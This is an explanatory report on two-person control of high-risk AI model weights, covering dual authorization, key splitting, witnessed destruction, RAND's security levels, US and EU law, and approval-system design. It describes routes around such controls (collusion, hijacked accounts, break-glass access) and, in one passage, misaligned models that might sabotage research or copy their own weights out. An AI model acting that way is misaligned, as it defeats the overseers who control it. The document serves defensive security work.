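# Two-Person Control and Witnessed Destruction of High-Risk AI Model Weights

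## Why weights call for two people, and what the controls are

Dual control is any rule that requires at least two people for a sensitive action. Banks use it for vaults, armies for nuclear weapons, and cipher offices for their keys. Some AI developers now use it for model weights, the trained numbers that hold a model's abilities. The few actions that matter are copying the weights out of secure storage, releasing the decryption keys, and destroying the weights. AI companies have published little about how well such rules work in their own facilities, so most of the evidence comes from older fields, and some of it applies poorly to model weights.

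### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 security and AI experts about weight theft, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training produces weights that are stored in a file, terabytes in size for the biggest models, and anyone who has the file can avoid those training costs. RAND counted only two other things a thief would need. The first is computing power to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word on average). The second is the model's architecture, the layout of its network, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might be able to work out from them.

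Someone who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can screen inputs and outputs, look for abuse and close accounts, but all of this happens on the developer's machines. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's description of the security around its Claude models, gives this as the reason for guarding weights in particular, since a thief could run the model on outside machines without monitoring or time limits. The stolen model would still have the refusals it learned in training, but Anthropic thinks further training would probably remove them easily.

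Once model weights leak, no one can recall the copies. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

### One insider or one hijacked account

Many of the defenses around a valuable file are designed to keep outsiders out and do little to stop someone with authorized access. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) recounts how Ding used routine credentials and approved tools to upload more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account over about a year. The files concerned chips and data centers, not weights. Weights are far bulkier than documents, so a slow leak of this kind would be easier to notice, but someone with authorized access to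 them poses the same problem.

A newer case is weaker evidence. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No court has yet ruled on the charge, and OpenAI reported no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

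Outsiders can also use an insider's access. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI, using an Anthropic model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached internal systems, including the company's main code repository. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that OpenAI says it does not keep weights in that repository. On a server, a request from a hijacked account looks the same as one from a dishonest employee, because both come from a valid login with the required permission. RAND therefore expects measures against insiders to reduce the risk from impostors as well.

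Under dual control, one login is not enough to access the weights. A thief also has to bribe, threaten or fool a second person, or hijack their account, and someone may report any attempt. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets another person's authorization on the spot. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic claims only that this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

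Anthropic did not claim the rule would reliably stop a determined insider. Its 2025 standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. These are the people who would file requests under the rule. On a strict reading, Anthropic promised more protection against the theft of an honest employee's account than against a dishonest employee with a reason to request access.

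### Five controls, applied to one file

Suppose a developer keeps one encrypted weights file on a server, along with a key that decrypts it.

**Dual authorization** means a system carries out an action only after two authorized people approve it. For example, when an engineer enters a command to copy the weights to another data center, the server holds the command until a colleague approves it from a separate account. The two need not be in the same building. Requiring both approvals stops a lone insider or an attacker with a single stolen login. However, the colleague approves a description of the action, and that description may be false.

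**Two-person integrity** is more demanding. It requires that nobody is ever alone with the protected item and that each person can detect a wrong act by the other. For example, two custodians (people whom the company has formally entrusted with weights or a share of the keys) enter the server room together. One swaps a failed drive while the other makes sure the old drive goes into the safe. This catches tampering that would leave no trace in a log, but it depends on both people being competent. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, says that *two-person control* requires continuous surveillance by two people who both know the security requirements. An accountant standing beside a storage engineer would provide the second person but could not reliably detect a wrong act by the engineer.

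Official terminology is inconsistent. NIST's entry for *dual authorization* requires the presence of two people who can each spot an error, which is really two-person integrity. NIST's catalogue of security controls uses the same name for a mechanism that needs two approvals, and gives "two-person control" as a synonym. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest protection of AI models, quotes the catalogue's version. Anyone comparing two companies' policies should therefore look at what the second person has to do, see and know, rather than at the label.

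**Split knowledge** divides a secret so that no one person holds enough to use it. Suppose the key K is 256 random bits. One custodian receives a fresh random string R of the same length. The other receives a string with a 1 wherever K and R differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The custodians can recover K by combining their strings, but neither string alone reveals anything about it. Cutting the key in half would not meet the requirement in NIST's *split knowledge* entry that a component reveal nothing about the key, because each holder would know 128 of the bits. The split stops a custodian from decrypting a stolen copy alone, but it does not protect the weights once a computer has reassembled the key and decrypted the file.

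**A quorum**, or m-of-n rule, lets any m out of n named people act together. Two-of-five key splitting can be illustrated with a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each of five custodians holds one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. Three-of-five uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with whole numbers modulo a large prime. A quorum can also govern approvals, with no key to divide.

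**Witnessed destruction** requires one person to destroy the drives and another to confirm it. A technician shreds the drives, and a witness who takes no part in the shredding checks each serial number against the list of items beforehand and signs the record afterwards. This stops the technician from keeping a drive or signing for destruction that never happened, but it has no effect on drives that were never listed.

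### What gets past two people

Two people who collude can still steal the weights, as one person could without the control. NIST suggests rotating the duties so that the same pair do not always approve each other's requests. But a second person can also help without conspiring. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that another Google employee had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. A colleague can do a favor like that without knowing what it conceals, and an approver can grant a request just as unknowingly.

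Both approvers can also be honest and wrong. If a request describes a transfer to an attacker's destination as a routine backup, a second person who reads the same false description adds little protection. An attacker who hijacks two accounts can supply both approvals without persuading anyone, and Hacktron's researchers got into the accounts of several employees. Extra login steps give only limited protection, since RAND found that slightly more advanced trickery defeats the most common kinds of multifactor authentication.

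Two-person control can be bypassed in several ways. RAND's experts described staff in operations or legal departments who have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys. This is planned emergency access that lets someone act without the usual second approval, with a log and a review afterwards. RAND was particularly worried about it because it bypasses many defenses at once, and noted that code systems with multiparty authorization commonly have a similar emergency route. Exceptions, which are recorded permissions not to follow a control, have a similar effect. Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work in 2025. An attacker can also imitate a model without obtaining the weights or involving a custodian, by putting many questions to it through its public interface and training another model on the answers.

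### Two ways to fail

A scheme fails when it lets a wrong action through or blocks an action that somebody urgently needs. Under an m-of-n rule, m people acting together can misuse the key, and the absence of n − m + 1 people prevents anyone from using it. Under two-of-two, two people can misuse the key and one person's absence blocks its use. Under three-of-five, both numbers are three.

Suppose each custodian answers a call at night nine times out of ten, independently of the others. A single custodian is then available 90% of the time, and a two-of-two pair only 81%. Two-of-three reaches about 97%, and three-of-five about 99%. A larger pool can therefore more than make up for the availability lost by requiring two people, but it adds people to vet and shares to protect. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since one network outage can make all five custodians unreachable.

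Which failure is worse depends on the action. Holding a copy request until morning delays a researcher by some hours, but an order to cut off thieves who are downloading the weights cannot wait for a second signature. NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals wherever public safety may need an immediate response. Blocking can also be permanent, since nobody can decrypt the file again if one of two custodians loses a key component and no backup exists.

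### Why destruction is different

A mistake in granting access can usually be corrected when the permission expires or an administrator revokes it, and little harm is done if no copy of the weights has left. But a developer that destroys the last copy of the wrong model, or of the right model on a forged order, has to train it again.

The opposite error, believing that a model is gone when a copy survives, is harder to see. Once a company believes it has destroyed a model, it has no reason to keep paying for guards, monitoring and custodians. Any surviving copy is then less secure than before, with the same abilities and nobody watching it. According to RAND, such copies include backups, checkpoints (intermediate versions that developers save during training) and temporary copies that researchers kept after they no longer needed them. Companies outside AI have repeatedly thrown away hard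 drives with recoverable data on them, and attackers once took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment.

The witness's signature is a compliance record, a term for logs, signed forms, audits and inspection reports on whether people followed a control. It can show that a particular drive was shredded, but not that no other drive held the weights. Sanitization, which means making the data on a storage device unrecoverable to a stated level of effort, has the same limit because it also deals with one device at a time.

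Cryptographic erasure instead destroys every copy of the decryption key, which makes the encrypted files unreadable wherever they are. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, the custodians must destroy at least three, because destroying only two would leave enough to rebuild it. They must also destroy any whole copy of the key and any unencrypted copy of the weights.

### Where the rules came from

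Pedersen's *Two Person Control* (2017) reviewed the origins of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Much of the language about keys came from finance. ATIS's telecommunications glossary adapts its definition of *split knowledge* from X9.24, a banking standard for managing cipher keys. Government cipher offices adopted two-person integrity for keying material because a thief who copies a key can read everything it protects. For nuclear weapons, the worry was use as well as theft. The US Army's training text *Two-Person Rule* requires at least two authorized people wherever someone could reach a nuclear or chemical weapon, and each must be able to detect an incorrect act. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* bars any lone individual from unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

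Model weights are more like a cipher key than a warhead because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inventory would show that a warhead was missing, but not that a file had been copied. Nuclear practice is therefore a better guide to how two people should act when handling weights together than to how a company should keep count of its copies.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND also proposed a scale for the security of weights, which sorts systems by the attackers they can probably withstand.

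| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

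RAND's scale does not address insiders or include approval by more than one person until SL3. RAND warned that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system that stops at SL2. The experts largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. It meant the scale as a rough guide, not a compliance regime.

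Later work has built on it. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers level 5, whose controls include dual authorization, and is meant to make that level reachable by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls for level 3, which RAND's researchers think an organization could put in place within six to twelve months.

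## Choosing which actions need two people and who they should be

A company that wants two-person control first has to decide which actions require it. People couldn't approve every use of the weights, because all day servers read them to answer customers, researchers run experiments on them, and software copies them between machines. Two public standards and one company's policy name different actions that need a second person.

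| | Actions that need a second person | Who takes part | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3 (2024) | Each authorized copy of the full weights; every update to sensitive code | For a copy, several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer; for code, at least two people | Approvers fix the number of copies in advance; security staff review any sensitive action before it runs |
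| Thiergart and colleagues, level 5 draft (2026) | Commands that the organization chooses, mainly on protected models and their keys; presence in protected zones | At least one top-tier custodian in every weight operation; two authorized people in a zone at all times | Split keys or an approval system enforce the rule |
| Anthropic (2025) | Any employee's access to weights | The employee and "a second party" | Physical security key, stated reason, approval at the time of the request, automatic expiry |

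Only Anthropic's entry describes a system that a developer says it runs. RAND wrote its level 3 as guidance. The level 5 draft, whose control AC-3(2) covers dual authorization, is optional and unfinished. Version 0.1 seems to be the latest, and much of the detail about people is in a separate document. The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed does not mean endorsement.

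Requiring a second person is most useful when a wrong action does lasting harm, the action is rare, and it can wait. Copying a whole model to a new building meets all three conditions. Most other actions fall between that and answering a customer's question, which meets none.

### Reading the weights

When a customer puts a question to a chatbot, a server reads the weights but only text comes out. When an engineer opens the raw file, the engineer can take it. RAND's level 3 treats these very differently. The public can use the model, but even authorized staff get no direct read access on an ordinary machine. They have three ways to work:

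- They use a narrow interface that the security team has certified as hard to abuse.
- They run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. RAND caps this group at 100 people.
- They work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. The cap here is 50 people.

Only 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

One session of direct access may be enough to take all the weights, which is a reason to require a second person. The argument against it is that researchers need access often, because many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals only work with the full weights. The second person's oversight is also limited. At Anthropic, an approval grants access for a period of time, so the approver judges the reason given at the start, not each command that follows.

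Limits on output can provide some of the protection that a second approver would. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, so a single researcher would need 1,000 months to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less. At a tenth, one researcher would need 100 months. Two working together would still need 50 months, whereas they could defeat an approval rule at once. But if all 50 accounts in RAND's example were used for theft, it would take only two months. A company therefore also needs a cap on total output, and RAND suggests less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

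Someone with physical access to the machines may be able to bypass software limits. Under the level 5 draft, only top-tier custodians may enter the protected zones unescorted, and even they must not be there alone. Everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted by a custodian at all times, and the company logs what they do. RAND's level 4 is stricter about entry because guards and electronic systems must stop even two people together from reaching the machines without further approval. Two-person access requires more staff, since two cleared people have to be on site to replace a drive that fails overnight.

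### Copying them and moving them elsewhere

Copying the weights is the action that most clearly needs a second person. RAND requires "multiple people" to approve it each time, such as when the company equips a new data center. The company must record every copy and keep all of them inside the same system of access controls. RAND doesn't say how many people "multiple" means, so an executive and one other person would satisfy the wording.

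One approver has to be able to refuse a team in a hurry, so an executive is a sensible choice. But executives are busy and may know little about the storage system, so another approver has to check the details.

It is hard for two people to approve every copy because software makes copies constantly. Training saves checkpoints, and a server loads the weights into memory whenever it restarts. Two people can instead approve the setup that makes these automatic copies, including how many it may make and where they may go, and the software can then make them without further approval. At RAND's security level 3, researchers cannot make an extra copy on their own, so a copy anywhere else should be easy to notice.

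Moving weights to another site or a cloud host also raises the question of who can access the copy there. An approver in the developer's office can check the destination but cannot watch the host's staff. RAND's level 3 bars third-party services from any access to the weights. If the weights are in a cloud, it requires a network dedicated to sensitive data and machines that no other organization uses. Anthropic requires outside partners to have security equivalent to its own, and its list of controls includes code review by several people and approval for deploying models. The list does not specifically mention two-person approval for a host's own administrators. A developer that relies on its two-person rule should therefore write the same rule into the hosting contract, since the rule may not otherwise cover the host's staff.

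The level 5 draft deliberately makes weights slow to move. Each copy is kept in an enclave, an isolated network inside a single facility, and any transfer too large for the enclave's narrow outbound link has to travel on encrypted physical media. One person could carry the drive while a second, who never handles it, releases the key once the receiving site confirms that the drive has arrived. The usual objection that a second person causes delay is weak here, because the drive already has to travel by road.

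### Releasing keys and changing the rules

A decryption key opens every copy encrypted with it, including a stolen one, so wrongly releasing one key can do as much harm as wrongly making many copies. Thiergart and colleagues therefore name both keys and the models themselves as the main candidates for dual authorization.

Servers need keys all the time. If two custodians had to act whenever a machine restarted, a power cut at night would take the model offline until both had logged in. A company can avoid this by having two people approve a list of machines that then receive keys automatically. Two people would also have to act to add a machine to the list, take a key out of the system or rebuild one from its shares. RAND's level 5 also forbids any alternative way of recovering a lost key. This gives thieves one less way to get the key, but the company could be locked out permanently.

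A company that guards only the weights file would miss changes to the access rules, which don't touch the weights. An administrator might add a friend to the list of approvers, extend a permission from an hour to a month, or switch off the second approval. RAND treats as sensitive any code that can access the weights and any code or settings that affect the system's security. It requires two approvers for updates and rules out workarounds, such as a "force submit" feature or editing the files directly. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and it assigns teams to own the critical parts.

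At level 4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and approving it. This is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. The wait gives other people time to notice, so it offers some protection even when both approvals are bad. It would also delay urgent repairs to the same code.

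NIST's warning about dual authorization in emergencies matters most here. A company can act on it by letting any one person on call revoke a permission, freeze a transfer or cut a network link, while requiring two people to reverse any of these steps. A malicious employee could misuse this power to lock colleagues out, but the company can undo a lockout, unlike a theft.

### Deleting and restoring

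RAND's levels deal with theft, so they don't cover deletion. The level 5 draft also covers keeping models intact and available, so a company that follows it could add deletion to the commands that require two people.

Deleting the last good copy of a model should require two people, but deleting a stray copy from a researcher's folder should not. If removing a stray copy took two signatures and a day's wait, people would put it off and the copy would stay there. The rule can instead depend on which copies would remain. One person may remove a surplus copy, but two must approve the deletion of backups or of the last working copy. The system has to count the copies itself, because otherwise one person could delete them all in turn by calling each one surplus. How a company decides to destroy a model altogether is a separate matter.

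Restoring weights from backup creates a new copy. It can also bring back an old permissions list that includes people who have since left, or a model that the company meant to retire. But people usually restore from backup during an outage, when waiting for a second person does the most harm. A single engineer could reasonably restore weights to the same protected machines under the current access rules, since the weights end up nowhere new. Restoring them anywhere else should need the same approvals as any other copy. At RAND's level 5, security takes such priority over availability that staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production.

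### When there are too many requests

Suppose 100 researchers each ask for access twice a day and a proper check takes five minutes. That makes 200 requests and almost 17 hours of checking every day, or 50 minutes for each of 20 approvers. If the approvers take only 15 seconds per request, the total falls to 50 minutes a day across the whole company, but they are signing requests with almost no checking.

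A researcher who waits hours for each approval has good reason to ask for permissions that last longer than the work requires, borrow a colleague's session, or keep a private copy for next time. Each of these workarounds leaves the weights less safe than they would be under a looser rule that people followed. RAND accepts that its security review at level 3 may cause significant delay.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access, for example in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. At levels 4 and 5, the measures that most reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial, and estimates of their benefits and drawbacks varied widely. Because these are opinions rather than measurements of lost research time, they show that the trade-off is real but not how to balance security against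 productivity and collaboration.

RAND's main answer is to let researchers do more of their work through a constrained interface, so that fewer requests for raw access need approval. The level 5 draft takes a similar approach. It bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, and experiments that AI models write and run take place outside them, in confined environments. A company with too many requests should therefore ask why so many people need direct access to the weights before it adds approvers.

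### Choosing the two people

A policy should first state whether the requester counts as one of the two people. At Anthropic the requester does, so only one other person checks the request. RAND says at least two people must approve a code update, which could mean the author and one reviewer or two reviewers besides the author. Requiring two reviewers besides the author is safer but takes twice as much reviewing.

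The published rules leave the choice of approver fairly open. Anthropic's description specifies only "a second party", the level 5 draft sets a rank, and RAND calls for an executive to approve copies. Under these rules, a manager could ask a subordinate to approve the manager's own request. An approver needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it later, which is hard when the requester decides on the approver's promotion, and not much easier when the two share a launch deadline. It is better to choose the second person from a different reporting line, and the security team is the natural place to look. RAND's level 4 includes a security team with the power to resist pressure from other parts of the company. Likewise, if the chief information security officer asks for a copy, the other approver should not be on that officer's staff.

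However, the people who can best tell whether an experiment needs the raw weights tend to work beside the person asking, which makes them less independent. A security engineer can check the destination, the amount of data and how long the permission lasts, but may have to trust the requester about the scientific reason. For rare and serious actions, a company can use both, with a colleague confirming the need and a security engineer confirming the route. For everyday access, it probably has to pick one, and the security engineer is the better choice because the approver is there to catch theft, and an honest but unnecessary experiment does little harm.

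An AI model should not count as one of the two people who control its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat. A model can still help by flagging odd requests for a human approver, and Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files.

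**Vetting.** The level 5 draft sorts every job into five tiers, with weight custodians at the top. Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company also interviews candidates for the top two tiers and their references. Custodians accept some restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company screens people again every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. RAND's level 3 is meant for weaker attackers, yet it calls for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems. The draft adds intensive monitoring of custodians between screenings, but the difference still suggests that both intervals are judgment calls.

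Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can vet people only to a limited extent, and they leave open whether governments would have to help. They also give this limit as a reason for dual authorization, since a company that cannot be sure of any one custodian should avoid depending on one.

NIST's advice to rotate the duties works only if the requester cannot choose the approver. Suppose a dishonest custodian has one accomplice among four possible approvers. If the system picks the approver at random, it will pick the accomplice one time in four. But if the custodian can withdraw a request and file it again, the chance of getting the accomplice at least once in four tries is 68%. The system therefore has to record withdrawn and refused requests and show them to the next approver.

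Rotation also makes warning signs easier to miss. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases that led to convictions for taking data from an employer, people had noticed worrying or changed behavior before the arrest. Someone who works with a custodian every week is more likely to notice such behavior than someone who meets the custodian once a quarter. Rotation is also harder with a small pool, since three custodians can form only three pairs. The level 5 draft requires only one of the two people in a weight operation to be a top-tier custodian, so a company could rotate the other place among a larger group of vetted staff.

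### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The main AI safety laws require developers to protect their weights but do not name dual control as a method. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law therefore clearly covers insiders, but it leaves the choice of control to the developer. The definition of a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone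 would not meet that part of the definition.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists protection for unreleased weights among the subjects that a developer's framework must cover. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, they must also hire independent auditors every year to assess their internal controls. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has a comparable law that doesn't require audits. The three states' laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in those states can use their models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI has published a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework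 designed to match these laws.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on, but it does not mention a second approver. Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is one way for companies to show that they comply.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do and whether they hack into systems. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include nothing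 about weights or dual control.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the January deadline with standards that don't specify who may copy its weights.

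A voluntary two-person rule can become legally binding. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that writes dual control into its framework will have to practice it. From January 2027, the same law prohibits material misrepresentations about compliance with a framework, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). This gives outsiders a way to hold a company to its word, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, because a promise of "appropriate access controls" would be much harder to break than a promise that two named roles approve every copy.

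## Building an approval system that one person cannot bypass

A rule that two people must approve each copy does little if one of them can still make the storage server copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways to enforce the rule. One is an approval workflow, software that holds a command until both approvals arrive. The other is to split knowledge of the decryption key between custodians. Workflows are easier to run every day, but anyone who can change the software can switch off the rule. A split key still protects the weights if someone tampers with the software, at least until the custodians combine their shares, but someone has to gather the custodians each time. A developer can use both, so that the workflow controls which copies are allowed and the weights stay unreadable without a valid approval.

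### One request, from login to log entry

Suppose an engineer asks to copy a model to a new data center. The system first has to verify who is asking. A login from that morning is weak proof because the browser keeps a session token, a string accepted in place of the password, and a thief who steals the token doesn't have to log in. The engineer should therefore touch a physical security key again for this particular request. Registering a new security key should also take two people, since an administrator who could add one to a colleague's account alone could approve requests as that colleague.

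The engineer then gives a reason, which should name the project and its manager so that the approver can call the manager. A reason like "needed for deployment" is hard to check. The reason is the easiest part of the request to fake, so the software should pass it to the approver without following any instructions in it.

Next, the approver has to see exactly what will happen. The software should build the description the approver sees from the command that will run, never from the engineer's summary. For a copy, the description needs only the model, the receiving machines, the number of copies and when the permission ends. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, confirms that it is the right model. The approver should read all this on a device that the engineer doesn't control.

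The second person approves the command by signing it digitally. The approver's security device combines the command with a private key to produce a number, the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this person signed this exact command. If someone changes the destination afterwards, the check fails. The command also needs a serial number that works only once, or the engineer could reuse the approval for a second copy.

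The approval grants a permission that soon expires. At RAND's level 3, nobody has persistent access, and people have to renew their permissions periodically. The permission should also fix the destination and the number of copies, because a time limit alone doesn't prevent extra copying. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can move one terabyte in about 13 minutes, so an hour is long enough to make four copies of a one-terabyte file.

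A separate service then makes the copy. It checks the signatures again, checks the current list of approvers, and sends the weights in encrypted form. If the engineer were instead given an administrator's login for an hour, they could run a command the approver had not agreed to.

The service writes a log entry before it starts a copy and another when it finishes, so an interrupted copy also leaves a trace. If the log is unavailable, the service should block the copy. RAND's level 4 requires hardware that prevents anyone from editing the log, such as a one-way link that sends entries to a separate network.

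### Moving the lock from the file to the key

An approval workflow cannot stop an administrator from copying the weights straight from the disk. If the company encrypts the weights in storage, that copy is unreadable without the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide for running models without exposing their weights or users' data, describes a common arrangement. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which stays in a separate key service, encrypts the data key. The company can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. The encrypted file still needs some protection, because a thief could take it and wait years for a chance to get the key.

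The master key can be stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. Many of these modules can enforce a quorum, such as by requiring two of three custodians to insert smart cards before the module unlocks a data key. The module always holds the whole master key, but no custodian can operate the module alone. The data key leaves the module, however, and any machine that receives it can decrypt the weights. In 2024 RAND proposed, as one option for level 5, developing a device that would hold the weights themselves and could run or fine-tune the model but never output the weights.

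### Sharing one key among three custodians

If the module breaks, the custodians need a way to restore the master key, and none of them should hold a full backup. Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, solves this with the lines and curves described earlier. For an m-of-n scheme, a computer picks a prime number p that is larger than both the key K and n. It also picks m − 1 random whole numbers below p, and uses them to form a polynomial:

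f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any m of them can work out the polynomial and compute the key, f(0).

For example, in a 2-of-3 scheme with the key 20 and the prime 31, the computer picks one random number, say 7, so f(x) = 20 + 7x.

| Custodian | 20 + 7x | Share (mod 31) |
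|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 34 | 3 |
| 3 | 41 | 10 |

If custodians 1 and 2 meet, they subtract their shares to find the slope of the line, which is 3 − 27 = −24, or 7 mod 31. They then go one step back from custodian 1's share to get the key, 27 − 7 = 20. Custodians 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they halve the difference between their shares. That difference is 10 − 27 = −17, or 14 mod 31, which gives the same slope of 7.

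From a single share, Custodian 1 knows only that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 27. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 27, a key of 1 with a slope of 26, and so on through all 31 possible keys. Because the computer chose the slope at random, the share doesn't make any key more likely than another.

Splitting the key protects it only while it is in pieces. The computer that splits the key and the computer that rebuilds it each hold the whole key, so anyone who controls either machine can keep a copy and use it without the custodians from then on. Custodians should therefore split and rebuild the key inside a hardware security module, not on a laptop.

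The basic method also cannot detect a false share. If custodian 2 hands in 4 instead of 3, the pair will compute a key of 19. The weights won't decrypt, and the numbers don't show which share was false. Extended versions, known as verifiable secret sharing, let the others check each share.

When a custodian leaves, the company can issue new shares of the same key. Adding 5, 10 and 15 to the three shares above gives 1, 13 and 25, which lie on a new line that still starts at 20. The departed custodian's old share can't be combined with a new one to rebuild the key. But any two old shares still could, so the remaining custodians have to destroy their old shares.

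### Signing without rebuilding the key

With a threshold signature, the custodians sign a command together without combining their shares. In a toy version using the numbers above, signing means multiplying the command's hash by the key and taking the remainder after dividing by 31. If the hash is 5, the correct signature is 20 × 5 = 100, which leaves 7. For custodians 1 and 2, the key equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 27 − 3 = 51, which leaves 20. Custodian 1 therefore sends 2 × 27 × 5, which leaves 22, and custodian 2 sends −3 × 5, which leaves 16. These add up to 38, which leaves 7, so the custodians have produced the correct signature without any computer calculating the key.

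In the toy version, anyone could divide custodian 1's message by 10 and find their share. Real schemes use arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. If the custodians also generate their shares jointly, the whole signing key never exists anywhere.

A drawback of common threshold signature schemes is that the finished signature doesn't show which custodians took part, so the log has to record their names separately. A company can instead give each custodian an ordinary signing key and require several signatures. These identify the signers, but each custodian then has a complete key to protect.

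A signature authorizes a command but does not decrypt anything, so the key service should release a data key only if it receives a validly signed command.

### Releasing keys only to approved machines

The data key should also go only to a machine that will use it as the approvers intended. Attestation provides evidence of this by having a chip measure the software it has loaded and sign the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a key service can use attestation.

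1. A program starts inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read.
2. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program and includes a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the chip's signature and compares the program with those it has approved.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the sealed environment can open it.

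No engineer ever handles the key. For especially risky models, the guide suggests keeping the key service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights.

This moves the power to whoever controls the approved programs. If the service accepts a program running in debug mode, an engineer can read the weights from outside the program. If a retired program stays on the approved list, an attacker can run it again and exploit the flaw that led the company to retire it. The person who compiles the program could also add code that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that companies that don't trust each other each compile the same source code and compare the results, and two employees could do the same.

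The hardware has gaps too. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that AI chip makers did not claim to protect against physical attacks. The researchers also found that current chips could not stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract the weights. Attestation therefore doesn't replace the two-person rule in the server room.

The methods differ in where the whole key exists.

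| Method | Where the whole key exists |
|---|---|
| Hardware security module with a quorum | Always inside the module |
| Shamir secret sharing | On the machine that splits it, and again on the machine that rebuilds it |
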